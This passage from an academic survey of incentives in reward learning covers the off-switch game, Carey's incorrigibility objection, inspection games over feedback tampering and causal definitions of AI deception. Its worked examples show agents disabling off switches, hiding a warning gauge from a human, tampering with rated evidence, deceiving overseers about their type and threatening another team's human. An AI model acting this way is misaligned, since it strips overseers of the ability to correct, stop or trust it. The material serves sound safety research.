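Everitt and Hutter propose keeping the likelihood open to correction. They apply TI-ignoring planning to the learning process itself, so the agent plans as if its way of learning will never change and has no reason to resist a change to it. If the inference goes wrong, the user can replace the learning process with one that always outputs the current reward function, which turns the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring planner. In the 2019 version, they warn that without such an arrangement, a direct learner with a bad likelihood may not tolerate correction.

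### An agent that could edit its own beliefs

A more radical worry is that an agent whose reward depends on its beliefs might alter its own memory, if it could, to make itself believe that all is well. Everitt and Hutter compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which lets people believe that the world is perfect.

They reply that the agents they consider choose actions by their current beliefs about what will happen, not by what they predict they will believe later. In the expert-and-fool example, suppose a direct learner can spend one action making itself certain that the user wants rocks. It would then collect n − 1 rocks with complete confidence. But when it decides whether to do this, it still thinks there is only an even chance that the user wants rocks, so it values the plan at 0.5(n − 1), the same as a visit to the fool, and has no reason to carry it out.

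An agent that scored plans by its future beliefs would value the same edit at n − 1, more than it could expect from asking the expert. Everitt and Hutter note that one could build such an agent by replacing its predictions of future states with predictions of its own future mental states. The defense therefore depends on which of these the system predicts.

The diagram partly supports the reply. Everitt and Hutter add a node I_t for the information the agent remembers at step t, and let the agent's earlier actions affect it. Every path from I_2 to a reward passes through the agent's action A_2, so by the second rule the agent can only have an incentive to keep its memory accurate. They say this covers many kinds of belief tampering but not all, because a diagram that fully represented the agent's beliefs would have to contain itself as a node.

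They also limit the claim to agents that plan with an explicit model of the world, and say the question may be subtler for agents without one. Even with a model, the answer depends on what we count as the agent. A policy trained inside a learned world model often exploits the model's errors to get high predicted reward that it can't get in reality. Everitt and Hutter treat the policy and the model together as the agent, and this combined agent doesn't gain by deceiving itself. If we instead treat the policy as the agent and the model as its environment, the policy has an incentive to exploit the model. They expect this failure to be comparatively benign, since an agent with badly wrong predictions usually becomes ineffective.

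### Steering the human and pressing for answers

We no longer assume that feedback only informs. The 2021 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper adapts its three assumptions about the reward function to the data that a direct learner gets from the user. Under these assumptions, a direct learner can have an incentive to influence the data only to make them more informative about the user's preferences.

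CIRL breaks the privacy assumption, under which the data can affect the state only through the agent's actions. The human in a CIRL game shows what she wants by acting in the same world as the robot, so each of her actions is both data and an event. The diagram therefore contains the path

A_1^R → S_2 ⇢ A_2^H → S_3 → R_3.

The robot's action changes the state, the human sees the new state and responds, and her response A_2^H changes the state that both care about. Because A_2^H is the human's decision, not the robot's, the robot can have a control incentive over it.

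Much of this influence is welcome. A robot that knows where the diamonds are might clear a path to them so that a human who is also looking finds one sooner. It clears the path to change what she does, and it learns nothing from the result. But the same incentive could lead a robot to lock a drawer to keep her from a tool it thinks she will misuse. Because they share a reward, the robot steers her toward what it believes is good for her by her own standard, so the safety of its influence depends on how accurate its beliefs are.

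An agent's incentive to gather information can also lead to trouble. Everitt and Hutter mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences. In the example, suppose the expert is reluctant and the agent needs k actions to get an answer from him. Persisting is worth 0.625(n − k), which is more than guessing is worth if k is less than n/5. With 100 actions left, the agent would badger him for up to 19 of them.

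In CIRL, the robot can take the burden on the expert into account. If the user dislikes having people badgered, that dislike is part of θ, and a robot that assigns it nonzero probability will factor it into its decisions. If the designers left it out of Θ, the set of possible preferences, the robot cannot learn it, however much people protest.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, also from 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues reduce the path through the human's decision to its smallest case. The robot is considering an action a, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

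- It can take action a at once, bypassing the human, for a reward of U. Disabling its off switch is one way to do this.
- It can propose a and wait. The human either lets it proceed, for a reward of U, or switches it off, for a reward of 0.
- It can switch itself off, for a reward of 0.

Write π^H(U) for the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. The robot's incentive to leave the decision to her is

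Δ = E[π^H(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

which is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when U is not negative. In that case Δ can never be below zero, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U is 2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has expected value 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. Waiting has expected value 1.4, because the human blocks the action whenever it is bad, so Δ is 0.9. The robot gains by waiting even though it assigns probability 0.7 to the action being good.

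The robot gains from waiting because the human's choice carries information about U. If she pressed the switch at random, for example with probability 0.5, waiting would be worth half of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and shutting down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, which a robot has no reason to welcome.

Real people make mistakes, and the robot's tolerance for them depends on how much it still has to learn. In the table, the values stay at 2 and −3, the robot's confidence that the action is good varies, and the human is assumed to choose wrongly equally often in both cases.

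| Robot's probability that U = 2 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

The paper uses a more realistic error model, in which the human is less likely to err when more is at stake, and finds the same pattern. A robot with little uncertainty and a very unreliable overseer bypasses her. The authors don't think this is always wrong. For example, they say an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

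The last row looks the same whether or not the robot's certainty is justified. A robot that has correctly learned what someone wants loses little by ignoring her mistakes, but one that is equally confident and wrong will also treat her attempt to stop it as a mistake.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, criticize the original analysis for treating the human as an irrational player instead of a full participant, and for calculating the robot's best action only under particular assumptions about its beliefs and the human's errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a stage in which the human communicates a preference and the robot estimates her utilities from it. The robot never disables its switch if she is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, the robot's uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient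 for it to leave the switch enabled. The paper concludes that designers shouldn't build such systems on machine learning models that give estimates without uncertainty.

The agent also has to be uncertain about the reward function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a negative result for agents that are uncertain about the state of the world but have a fixed reward function. In its setting, shutting down is worth 0 forever, some catastrophic states earn a positive reward by mistake, and one action permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. If the largest ordinary reward is M > 0 and γ is the weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before, an agent that never tampers can earn at most M/(1 − γ). Tampering earns more than 2γM/(1 − γ) from the following steps alone, and this bound is at least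 M/(1 − γ) when γ ≥ 1/2. Uncertainty about the state of the world gives this agent no reason to prefer the human's judgment to its own.

### Carey's objection and the replies to it

A robot waits for the human because it thinks her decision is evidence of what is valuable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that this reason disappears if the designers make a mistake in the robot's prior or in its set of possible reward functions. The paper presents four scenarios in which errors in the parameterized reward function remove the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. According to *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Carey worked, these scenarios violate the four conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues defined in 2015.

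The off-switch numbers, which are not from Carey's paper, show how this can happen. Suppose the action is really worth −3, but the designers' set of possible preferences contains only U = 2 and U = 1, which the robot considers equally likely. The robot then expects a value of 1.5 from acting at once. It would also expect 1.5 from waiting for a human who never errs, but only 1.35 if there is a 10% chance that she will switch it off, so it acts. When she protests, it can only conclude that she has made a mistake, because she would be wrong under both preferences it considers. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence, so a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero remains at zero.

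Carey concludes that we should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than that an entire prior and reward function are correct. The paper also discusses difficulties with simple attempts to get such guarantees from a value learner.

One reply is that an agent *should* sometimes ignore corrections. Everitt and Hutter accept that this is harmless when the correction is wrong, but a misspecified likelihood also makes the agent misjudge which corrections are wrong. Their proposal to let users correct the learning process is closer to what Carey asks for. It would be enough for the agent to be indifferent to changes in how it learns, even if its prior is bad, but that indifference has to work as designed.

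A second reply is to state exactly what has to go right. *Human Control* (2023) calls an agent shutdown aligned if it never keeps running when a vigilant human would ask it to stop. The paper proves that a CIRL agent has this property if four conditions hold:

- The agent can work out, from what it observes, a hidden variable that the human may see directly.
- The agent controls whether it shuts down.
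- The human never requests a shutdown that isn't needed.
- Apart from that hidden variable, the agent sees everything the human sees.

These conditions are sufficient, so a CIRL agent may still behave well when one of them fails. But few real overseers would meet the third condition, which rules out the mistaken presses that cause trouble in the off-switch game.

A later forum post, *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, agrees that corrigibility in CIRL is highly sensitive to the assumptions, but suggests treating it as a matter of degree, with "near-corrigible" behavior that may still protect against the most catastrophic outcomes. The off-switch arithmetic gives some support to this. Suppose the robot is 99.9% sure that its action is worth 2. If the remaining 0.1% is a loss of 3, the robot stops deferring to a human who errs more than about 0.15% of the time. If the remaining 0.1% is a loss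 of 1,000, it keeps deferring up to an error rate of about 33%. A very confident robot may therefore keep deferring on decisions that could go disastrously wrong, provided it gives the disaster some probability. Carey's objection is that a careless prior may give it none.

### A human who sees less than the robot

In the off-switch game, the human knows U exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the players may have different information about the world, and that a robot lacking a key fact may choose something the human knows to be disastrous. A different problem arises when the human lacks a fact the robot knows, as a variation on the game with invented numbers can show.

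A robot proposes to push a heavy load across a floor. The human knows whether she wants this done, and the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that she does. If she wants it, the result is worth 2 when the floor holds and −3 when it gives way. If she doesn't want it, the result is worth −1 on a sound floor and less on a bad one. The robot knows from a reliable instrument, which the human can't see, that the floor is sound. She would ordinarily give the floor an 80% chance of holding and approve a job she wants, since its expected value is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1. But a faulty gauge on the wall now reads "cracked", and if she sees it, she would switch the robot off. The robot can't speak to her, and she judges by what she sees, inferring nothing from the robot's behavior.

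If the robot waits for her decision, it gets 0. If it bypasses her, it gets 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. If it first covers the gauge and then waits, she approves the job when she wants it and refuses when she doesn't, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If covering the gauge carries no penalty, this is the robot's best plan.

The robot hides evidence from the human even though she is rational, it shares her reward and is uncertain about her preferences, and the off switch still works. In the diagram, her observation O_t^H now lies between the state and her decision, and the path A_1^R → O_2^H ⇢ A_2^H → S_3 → R_3 gives the robot an incentive to control what she sees. If the robot's instrument had been the faulty one, the robot would have hidden the warning and she would have approved a job that ended in a collapse.

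Letting the robot show her its reading would also be worth 1.8. By the robot's calculation, the honest plan is therefore only as good as the deceptive one, unless she places some value on being well informed.

She could also reach the right decision without a new channel by treating the request as information. If the robot asks permission only when the floor is sound and switches itself off otherwise, she can infer from a request that the gauge is wrong. She then approves the job when she wants it, again for a value of 1.8, and the gauge stays uncovered. This works only if she and the robot already agree on what a request means. The best pair of policies in a CIRL game presupposes such agreement, because it is the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned her preferences.

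## The human as a decision maker

In a CIRL game the human and the robot want the same thing, so most of what goes wrong between them comes from mistaken beliefs. Online reward modeling has no shared goal, because the agent earns whatever the reward model outputs, while the human cares about the state of the world and her own time. The diagrams of reward modeling so far show her feedback as a circle, a random event whose probabilities stay the same however the agent behaves. But a person will examine the evidence more closely if she suspects that someone has doctored it, and less closely after months of seeing nothing wrong. To represent this, the diagram needs a square for her feedback and a diamond for what she wants.

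### Diagrams with several agents

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduced a kind of influence diagram that can describe a game. It uses the same circles, squares, diamonds and information links as a single-agent diagram, but each square and diamond belongs to one of several agents. Each agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its own diamonds.

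A decision rule for a square gives the probability of each option for every combination of values that the agent might observe there. An agent's policy consists of decision rules for all its squares. Once every agent has a policy, every square behaves like a circle, and we can calculate each agent's expected utility. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a "best response" to the rest, meaning that no agent could increase its expected utility by switching to another policy while the others keep theirs.

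Drawing a person's decision as a circle therefore fixes her policy in advance. This is harmless if she would behave the same way whatever the agent did.

### When a decision depends on someone else's policy

Koller and Milch's main example involves tampering. Alice wants a view of the ocean from the patio she may build, and her neighbor Bob's tree is in the way. She can secretly poison the tree. Bob can't tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree looks sick and can hire a tree doctor, who makes it less likely to die.

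To decide whether to poison the tree, Alice needs to know how Bob will respond to a sick tree. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's policy. He cares whether the tree will die, and once he has seen that it is sick, it makes no difference how it got sick. In the journal version of the paper, Koller and Milch (2003) call decision X strategically relevant to decision Y if the person making Y needs to know the decision rule for X to choose well.

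They also give a test that uses only the graph. To find out whether decision D relies on decision D′:

1. Add an imaginary parent to D′, which stands for uncertainty about its decision rule.
2. Find the diamonds that belong to D's agent and lie downstream of D.
3. Check whether the imaginary parent is d-separated from those diamonds, given D and everything the agent observes when choosing D. If it is, D does not rely on D′.

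The test is sound and complete, like the path criterion for control incentives, so an open path means only that D may rely on D′.

A person's policy can still be relevant to a decision maker who has seen what the person did. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that decides whether to hire a worker. The worker knows whether he is hard-working or lazy and chooses whether to go to university. The algorithm observes whether he has a degree but not his temperament, which is what the company cares about. The best hiring decision still depends on the worker's policy, because a degree is a sign of hard work only if lazy people are less likely to get one. In the graph, the degree is a collider between the imaginary parent and the worker's temperament, so observing it opens the path between them.

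One can collect the answers in a relevance graph, which has an arrow between two decisions wherever one relies on the other. Decisions that rely on each other in a cycle have to be solved together, and the rest can be solved one at a time. This can save a great deal of computation. Koller and Milch solved a 34-player game in about an hour and 21 minutes, although its full game tree would have had 3^68 endpoints.

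### Reward modeling with two decision makers

To redraw reward modeling as a game, we make each D_t a decision node (square) that belongs to the human. She knows her preferences Θ^H, so an information link runs from Θ^H to D_t. Another runs from O_t^H, what she can see of the state S_t, to D_t. She also has a utility node (diamond) U_t^H at each step, with arrows from S_t and Θ^H. The agent's decision and utility nodes stay the same.

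The tampering path A_1 → S_2 → O_2^H ⇢ D_2 → R_2 remains. The decision on this path, D_2, belongs to the human, so the agent can still have a control incentive over the feedback. However, the designers no longer supply the probabilities for D_2 and must work them out from what the human wants, what she can see, and what she expects the agent to do.

The human's reading of the evidence then depends on the agent's policy. The test confirms this, since observing O_2^H does not block the path from A_1 through S_2 and S_3 to U_3^H. A spotless report is evidence of a good outcome if the agent never doctors its reports, but it gives her no information if the agent always produces a spotless one. Similarly, the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object earned good ratings from viewers who didn't know it could fake a grasp, but viewers who had caught it doing so once would rate the same picture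 differently.

She also gives feedback to change what the agent does next. Suppose that in the world of rocks and diamonds she values a diamond at 1 and a rock at 0.4. The agent collects whichever item she names, always finds a rock, and finds a diamond in one search out of four. Saying "diamond" gets her 0.25 per action on average, and saying "rock" gets her 0.4, so she says "rock". This teaches the agent to do what is best for her at its current level of skill, but a reward model that treats her feedback as her preference will wrongly rate rocks above diamonds. If the agent later learns to find diamonds four times in five, it will keep collecting rocks until she notices and changes her answer, and until then she will get 0.4 less per action than she could.

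The new diagram also raises the question of why the human would give feedback at all. Her last piece, D_3, affects the agent's reward R_3, but no path leads from it to any of her own utility nodes, so she has no reason to make it accurate. If it takes effort, she has a reason to skip it. Real systems usually keep using the reward model after an episode ends, which gives someone who will use the system herself a reason to give accurate feedback. A worker who rates outputs for an hourly wage has less reason to, and this difference is lost when the feedback is drawn as a chance node.

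### A game of checking

An inspection game, a well-known form in game theory, shows how much the human's own choices can matter. The numbers here are invented. The agent either works honestly or tampers with the evidence that the human will rate. The human either accepts the evidence or checks it, which lowers the human's payoff by 0.2. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice.

| | Human doesn't check | Human checks |
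|---|---|---|
| Agent works honestly | agent 0.6, human 1 | agent 0.6, human 0.8 |
| Agent tampers | agent 1, human −1 | agent 0, human −0.2 |

No pair of definite choices is stable. If the agent always works honestly, the human does better by not checking. If she never checks, the agent does better by tampering. If the agent always tampers, she does better by checking, and if she always checks, the agent does better by working honestly.

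Let c be the probability that the human checks and t the probability that the agent tampers. Tampering earns the agent 1 − c on average and honest work earns 0.6, so the agent is indifferent when c = 0.4. The human gets 0.8 − t on average if she checks and 1 − 2t if she doesn't, so she is indifferent when t = 0.2. In equilibrium the agent tampers 20% of the time, the human checks 40% of the time, and each gets 0.6 on average.

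Because the human and the agent have separate utility nodes, the diagram shows who gains from the tampering, and here neither does. The agent gets 0.6, the same as if it were always honest. The human would get 1 if the agent couldn't tamper, so she loses 0.4. She loses 0.24 from tampering she misses, 0.08 from tampering she catches, and 0.08 from checking.

Harsher penalties don't help the human in this equilibrium. If the agent got −1 for being caught instead of 0, she would need to check only 20% of the time to keep it indifferent between tampering and not tampering. But the agent would still tamper 20% of the time, because that rate makes her indifferent between checking and not checking, and her payoffs haven't changed. She would still get 0.6. Reducing the payoff she loses by checking does help. If she loses k per check, the agent tampers with probability k and she gets 1 − 2k, so with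 k = 0.05 the agent tampers 5% of the time and she gets 0.9.

Suppose the designers draw the human as a circle. They look at past records, find that she checked 10% of the work, and use that as a fixed probability. Tampering then earns the agent 0.9, compared with 0.6 for honest work, so the diagram predicts that it always tampers. The human gets −0.92. If the records had shown a rate of 50%, the diagram would have predicted that the agent never tampers. Either prediction is right only until she changes how often she checks. If she kept getting −0.92, she would start checking more, and if she never found anything wrong, she would start checking less.

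### Threats and commitments

The human would do better still if she could promise to check often enough that tampering is never worthwhile for the agent. Whether the agent should believe her depends on whether she would want to keep the promise.

Hammond and colleagues define subgames for influence diagrams. A subgame is a part of the diagram that can be solved on its own. It contains every node on a directed path between any two of its nodes and every node relevant to its decisions. A set of policies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach.

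In one example, two self-driving taxis choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one, and the second taxi sees where the first one stops. If the second taxi's policy is to stop at the expensive hotel whatever happens, the first taxi's best response is to go to the cheap one, and this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the first taxi went to the expensive hotel, the second would earn 3 at the cheap hotel and only 2 by joining it, so its policy contains a threat that it would not want to carry out. Only one of the game's three deterministic equilibria is subgame perfect.

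Threats to withhold approval can fail in the same way. Suppose the human can see that the agent has tampered and must decide whether to keep the work. The agent gets 1 if she keeps the tampered work, 0 if she throws it away, and 0.6 for honest work. The human gets 1 for honest work, 0.3 for keeping tampered work, and 0 for throwing it away. If the agent believes her threat to throw away tampered work, it works honestly. But once the agent has tampered, she does better by keeping the work. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the agent tampers and the human keeps the work.

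The paper also adapts the trembling hand equilibrium, which requires each policy to remain a best response when the other players make occasional mistakes. In its example, two governments use algorithms to decide whether to attack each other's computers. Both attacking and neither attacking are Nash equilibria, but only mutual attack is a trembling hand equilibrium, because not attacking stops being a best response if there is even a small chance that the other side will attack by accident.

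In the checking game, the human's announcement that she will check 41% of the work isn't credible. If the agent believed it and worked honestly, she would get 0.8 by checking and 1 by not checking, so she would stop checking. She needs a way to commit herself to that rate, such as software that picks 41% of the work at random and won't release the rest until somebody has checked the sample. In the diagram, we add a square for the checking rate, with an information link to the agent's decision, and turn the check into a circle that depends on the rate. The agent sees the rate, so its decision no longer relies on hers, and we can solve the game by working backwards. At 41%, the agent works honestly because tampering would earn it only 0.59.

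| What the human does | How often the agent tampers | Agent's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses freely, and checks 40% in equilibrium | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Checks 10%, whatever the agent does | always | 0.9 | −0.92 |
| Commits to checking 41% | never | 0.6 | about 0.92 |
| Commits to checking everything | never | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The commitment gains her about 0.32 over the equilibrium and leaves the agent no worse off. It also makes the circle accurate, since she has given up her freedom to respond.

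In practice, the human should commit to checking more than 41% of the work. At 41%, the agent's payoff is 0.59 if it tampers and 0.6 if it doesn't, and an agent that learns by trial and error may not be able to tell the difference. If it tampers anyway, she gets about −0.67. Checking 60% lowers her payoff by only 0.04 compared with checking 41% and not being tampered with. Penalties also become useful once she can commit. If the agent lost 1 when caught, she could deter it by checking just over 20% of the work, for a payoff of about 0.96.

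Checks can also fail, which is a more serious difficulty. If a check detects tampering with probability q, she has to check more than 0.4/q of the work. If q is 0.5, that is more than 80%, which leaves her with about 0.84. If q is 0.4 or less, even checking everything doesn't make honest work the better choice for the agent. Because the agent is tampering with evidence, a capable one may be able to lower q.

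### Four reasons to care about a decision

The checking game has two squares, but online reward modeling has two for every step, and solving it exactly may be hopeless. A graph can still show *why* an agent might care about each decision. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, identify four reasoning patterns, each of which corresponds to a pattern of paths in a multi-agent diagram:

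- Direct effect: the agent influences its own utility without any other agent's decision in between. In reward modeling, this is the path A_1 → S_2 → R_2, along which an agent earns reward for delivering a diamond.
- Manipulation: the agent changes what is good for another agent, who then looks after her own interests in a way that benefits the first. Suppose the AI city manager digs up half the route for its ring road before it asks for feedback. Residents who would have rejected the plan may now prefer a finished road to a trench.
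- Signaling: the agent knows something that another agent would like to know, and its action reveals it or conceals it. An example is the robot that asks permission to push its load only when the floor is sound.
- Revealing-denying: the agent controls whether another agent finds something out, and need not know it itself. The robot that covers the gauge does this.

Pfeffer and Gal prove that if a decision fits none of these four patterns, the agent has no reason to prefer one option to another, provided that agents never vary their behavior according to information that makes no difference to them. If the decision fits at least one pattern, then for some probabilities and utilities the agent does have a reason to prefer one option.

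Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games*, use this to remove decisions from a game before solving it. In their example, one player sees a card and tells a second player its value, truthfully or not. The second player wins $30 for guessing the card correctly. The first wins $10 if the guess is high, $5 if it is medium and $1 if it is low, whatever the card is. The first player therefore always wants the second to believe the card is high, so the second should ignore the message.

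An agent that earns reward only for a high rating is in the first player's position when it describes its own work. It benefits if the human thinks the work is good, whether or not it is, so its description carries no information unless she can check it. Antos and Pfeffer point out that their simplification discards some equilibria. In one of these, the first player always says "high" and the second always believes him. She loses nothing by this, because she has no better information and a guess of "high" is as good as any other. In reward modeling, a human would lose something by always believing the agent, because her rating trains the model.

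The patterns also help identify where to look for false information. Antos and Pfeffer (2011), in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, imagine an intelligence agency in which two members may be working against it. The members whose decisions involve manipulation, signaling or revealing-denying are the ones to suspect, and the patterns indicate which reports they might fabricate. This analysis doesn't require exact utilities, which designers of a learning system rarely have.

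### Deception as a difference in behavior

Signaling can be honest, so a definition of deception has to add something to it. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define deception by its effect on what the deceived person does. They avoid any reference to beliefs or intentions, which are hard to attribute to an AI system. Their definitions apply at a given Nash equilibrium and build on one another:

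1. An agent has an incentive to influence a variable if some other policy, one that is not a best response, would have led to a different outcome for that variable, however the other agents best responded to it.
2. It has an incentive to signal a fact V to a person if it has an incentive to influence her decision, but would have none if she could observe V directly.
3. It has an incentive to deceive her about V if it has an incentive to signal V, and she behaves differently from how she would if she could see V and chose her best response.

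The main example is a shutdown game. An AI is equally likely to be aligned with humans or not, and only the AI knows which. It chooses whether to help, and then the human decides whether to shut it down. The AI gets 1 for acting according to its type and −1 for acting against it. It also gets 10 if it keeps running and −10 if it is shut down. The human gets 1 for the right decision and −1 for the wrong one.

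In one equilibrium the AI always helps, and the human would shut it down only if it didn't. An unaligned AI gets 9 by helping and −9 by showing its type. If the human could see the type, she would shut down every unaligned AI, whatever it did, so the AI would have no way to influence her. Since she can't see it, she never shuts the AI down. All three conditions hold, and the AI has an incentive to deceive her about its type. She gets 0 on average instead of the 1 she would get if she knew the type. Because aligned and unaligned AIs are equally likely, she is indifferent about shutting down an AI that helps, so this equilibrium would no longer hold if unaligned AIs were slightly more common.

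Ward and colleagues prove that nobody can have an incentive to deceive a person about something she observes. In the checking game, the human gives up 0.2 utility for this protection, since a successful check adds an information link from the agent's choice to her decision. They also prove that a person does best when the other agent is truthful, as long as that agent affects her utility only through her own decisions. This condition often fails in reward modeling, because the agent's work affects her regardless of how she rates it.

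The definition covers cases that few people would call deception. In another of the paper's examples, an AI earns reward for accurate predictions about a diamond in a vault and gives them in coordinates too precise for a human to understand. She can only guess whether the diamond is there, and the definition counts this as an incentive to deceive her. But no path runs from her guess to the AI's reward, so by the first rule for reading diagrams the AI has no control incentive over her guess, and her confusion is a side effect. The paper suggests using control incentives in later work to separate intentional deception from cases like this one.

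The definition of deception also covers an agent that hides information it has never seen. For example, an AI in a nuclear command system wants to prevent any launch, and it can either deliver an intelligence report to a human or block it. The human wants to launch only if the report warns of an incoming attack. If an attack is more likely than not, she would launch without the report, so the AI delivers it. If an attack is less likely than not, she would not launch without the report, so the AI blocks it, which deceives her about its contents. According to the paper, a definition based on honesty, where an agent must accurately signal its own beliefs, would exclude this case. But an agent could meet that weaker standard by manipulating its own beliefs.

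By these definitions, whether the robot deceives the human by covering the faulty gauge depends on the choice of V. When the floor is sound, the human decides as she would if she could see it, so she is not deceived about the floor. But she would have acted differently if she had seen the gauge, so she is deceived about the gauge. A designer who wants to forbid deception in reward modeling therefore has to specify which facts the human is entitled to act on.

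### A human who reasons well and knows the game

An equilibrium describes what people do if they all reason correctly about one another. According to the lecture slides *RES Easter School*, experiments on people's first responses to new or complex games suggest that they don't think the way equilibrium often requires, though experience can bring them to the same result. In *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, however, Li and Schipper (2020) observed fairly high levels of reasoning in games where a seller with private information gives a buyer information that may be vague but can be verified. That setting is easier than feedback tampering, in which the agent can make the evidence false.

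People may also make better decisions when given advice. Antos and Pfeffer (2009), in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games*, generated advice from the reasoning patterns and gave it to some of the people playing a repeated game between an employer-like principal and an agent. These players performed better than those who received no advice.

The human and the AI system must also know the game they are playing. Designers can build or pre-train the AI system for its framework, as Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note, but they can't do the same for the human. She may not know that the agent can tamper, and so see no reason to check. She may also misjudge the agent's payoffs. If honest work is worth 0.5 to the agent instead of the 0.6 she assumed, a commitment to check 41% of the work won't deter tampering, which still yields 0.59. Designers can see how a reward model scores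 honest work, but they would have to imagine a particular kind of tampering to estimate its payoff.

The game also leaves out tampering that works only because people reason badly. The city manager's leading question about the journey to work, for example, doesn't change what is good for the residents or hide any fact from them. Perfect reasoners would remember the construction and the lost park and give the same answer however the manager put the question. The wording therefore fits none of the four reasoning patterns, and in an equilibrium analysis the manager would have no reason to care about it. Modeling the residents as a circle instead, with probabilities taken from how they really answer, would show the incentive.

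## Several people and several learning agents

The diagrams so far contain one human and one agent. When several people each have an agent that learns from their feedback, an agent may also gain by manipulating another agent's user. When one system learns from many people, each person may gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Manipulating another agent's human

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, consider two teams, each with a human and an AI agent that share a reward function. Only the human knows the function, so each team plays a CIRL game. Call the teams M, for manipulator, and T, for target. Team M's agent cares what team T's agent does, which depends on what that agent learns from its own human. The diagram therefore contains the path

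A^M ⇢ D^T ⇢ A^T → R^M.

Team M's agent acts (A^M), for instance by making a threat. Team T's human sees the threat and changes her feedback (D^T). Team T's agent learns from this feedback and chooses its action (A^T), which affects team M's reward (R^M). CIRL prevents an agent from changing its own standard by corrupting feedback, but it leaves this path open because the feedback trains a different agent.

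In slides from the previous year, *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2021) defines a manipulation incentive by two conditions on the graph:

1. The manipulator has a control incentive over the target's decision, so a path runs from the manipulator's decision through the target's decision to the manipulator's reward.
2. The manipulator can influence the target's reward, so a path runs from the manipulator's decision to that reward.

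The second condition doesn't require harm. An agent would also meet both conditions if it gave the other team's human useful advice and gained from her better decision. In a later forum post with the same title as the joint paper, Ward (2022) counts influence as manipulation only if the agent has an incentive to influence the target's action and the influence leaves the target worse off. If the influence leaves the target better off, he calls the incentive a cooperation incentive.

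### The vaccine game

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli illustrate the problem with a game about making two types of vaccine. A team's reward is θN_1 + (1 − θ)N_2, where N_1 and N_2 are the numbers of each type made and θ, between 0 and 1, is its human's preference for type 1. Each human says which type she prefers, and then each agent makes either 90 of one type or 50 of each. Team M's agent can commit to destroying all the vaccines unless team T's human gives the answer it wants. It needs to commit because carrying out the threat would also leave its own team with nothing.

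The paper doesn't work through the payoffs, but we can calculate them if both teams' vaccines count toward both rewards. Suppose θ is 0.8 for team M and 0.3 for team T. Without a threat, the agents make 90 of each type, and both teams get 90. If team T's human gives in and names type 1, the agents make 180 of type 1, which is worth 144 to team M and 54 to team T. If she refuses, she gets 0, so she gives in, and her agent then tries to produce type 1 even though she prefers type 2.

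### The shared value prior

The proposed remedy is the shared value prior, an assumption built into each agent that all humans have similar reward functions. Under this assumption, the answer from team T's human is evidence about what team M's human wants, and team M's agent loses that evidence if it dictates the answer. In the vaccine game, the prior assumes that the two values of θ differ by less than a small number ε, and Ward and his co-authors report that team M's agent no longer gains from manipulation when ε is at most 1/18.

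The number is 1/18 because 50 of each type are worth 50 to any team and 90 of type 1 are worth 90θ, so making only type 1 is better when θ is above 5/9, which is 1/2 + 1/18. Suppose team M's human names type 1 and team T's human names type 2. Their preferences lie on opposite sides of 1/2 and less than 1/18 apart, so team M's θ must be below 5/9. Team M's agent can therefore infer that it should make 50 of each. Without the answer from team T's human, it would have made 90 of type 1.

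To compare this gain with the gain from a threat, suppose that only team M's agent uses the prior and that all pairs of preferences consistent with it are equally likely. If the humans would name different types, a threat is worth 90 + 60ε to team M on average, and listening is worth 95 − 30ε, so listening is better when ε < 1/18. If the humans would name the same type, the threat changes nothing.

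The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised two objections in a comment on the forum post. The first is that the remedy is temporary, because an agent that has learned all it can about its reward no longer needs the other human's answers and will start manipulating her. For example, suppose team M's agent has learned that its own θ is exactly 0.54, while team T's human prefers type 2 and her agent knows only which type she names. Without a threat, team M gets 50 from its own vaccines and 41.4 from team T's, for a total of 91.4. With a threat, team M's agent still makes 50 of each type, but team T's agent makes 90 of type 1, which are worth 48.6 to team M and bring its total to 98.6.

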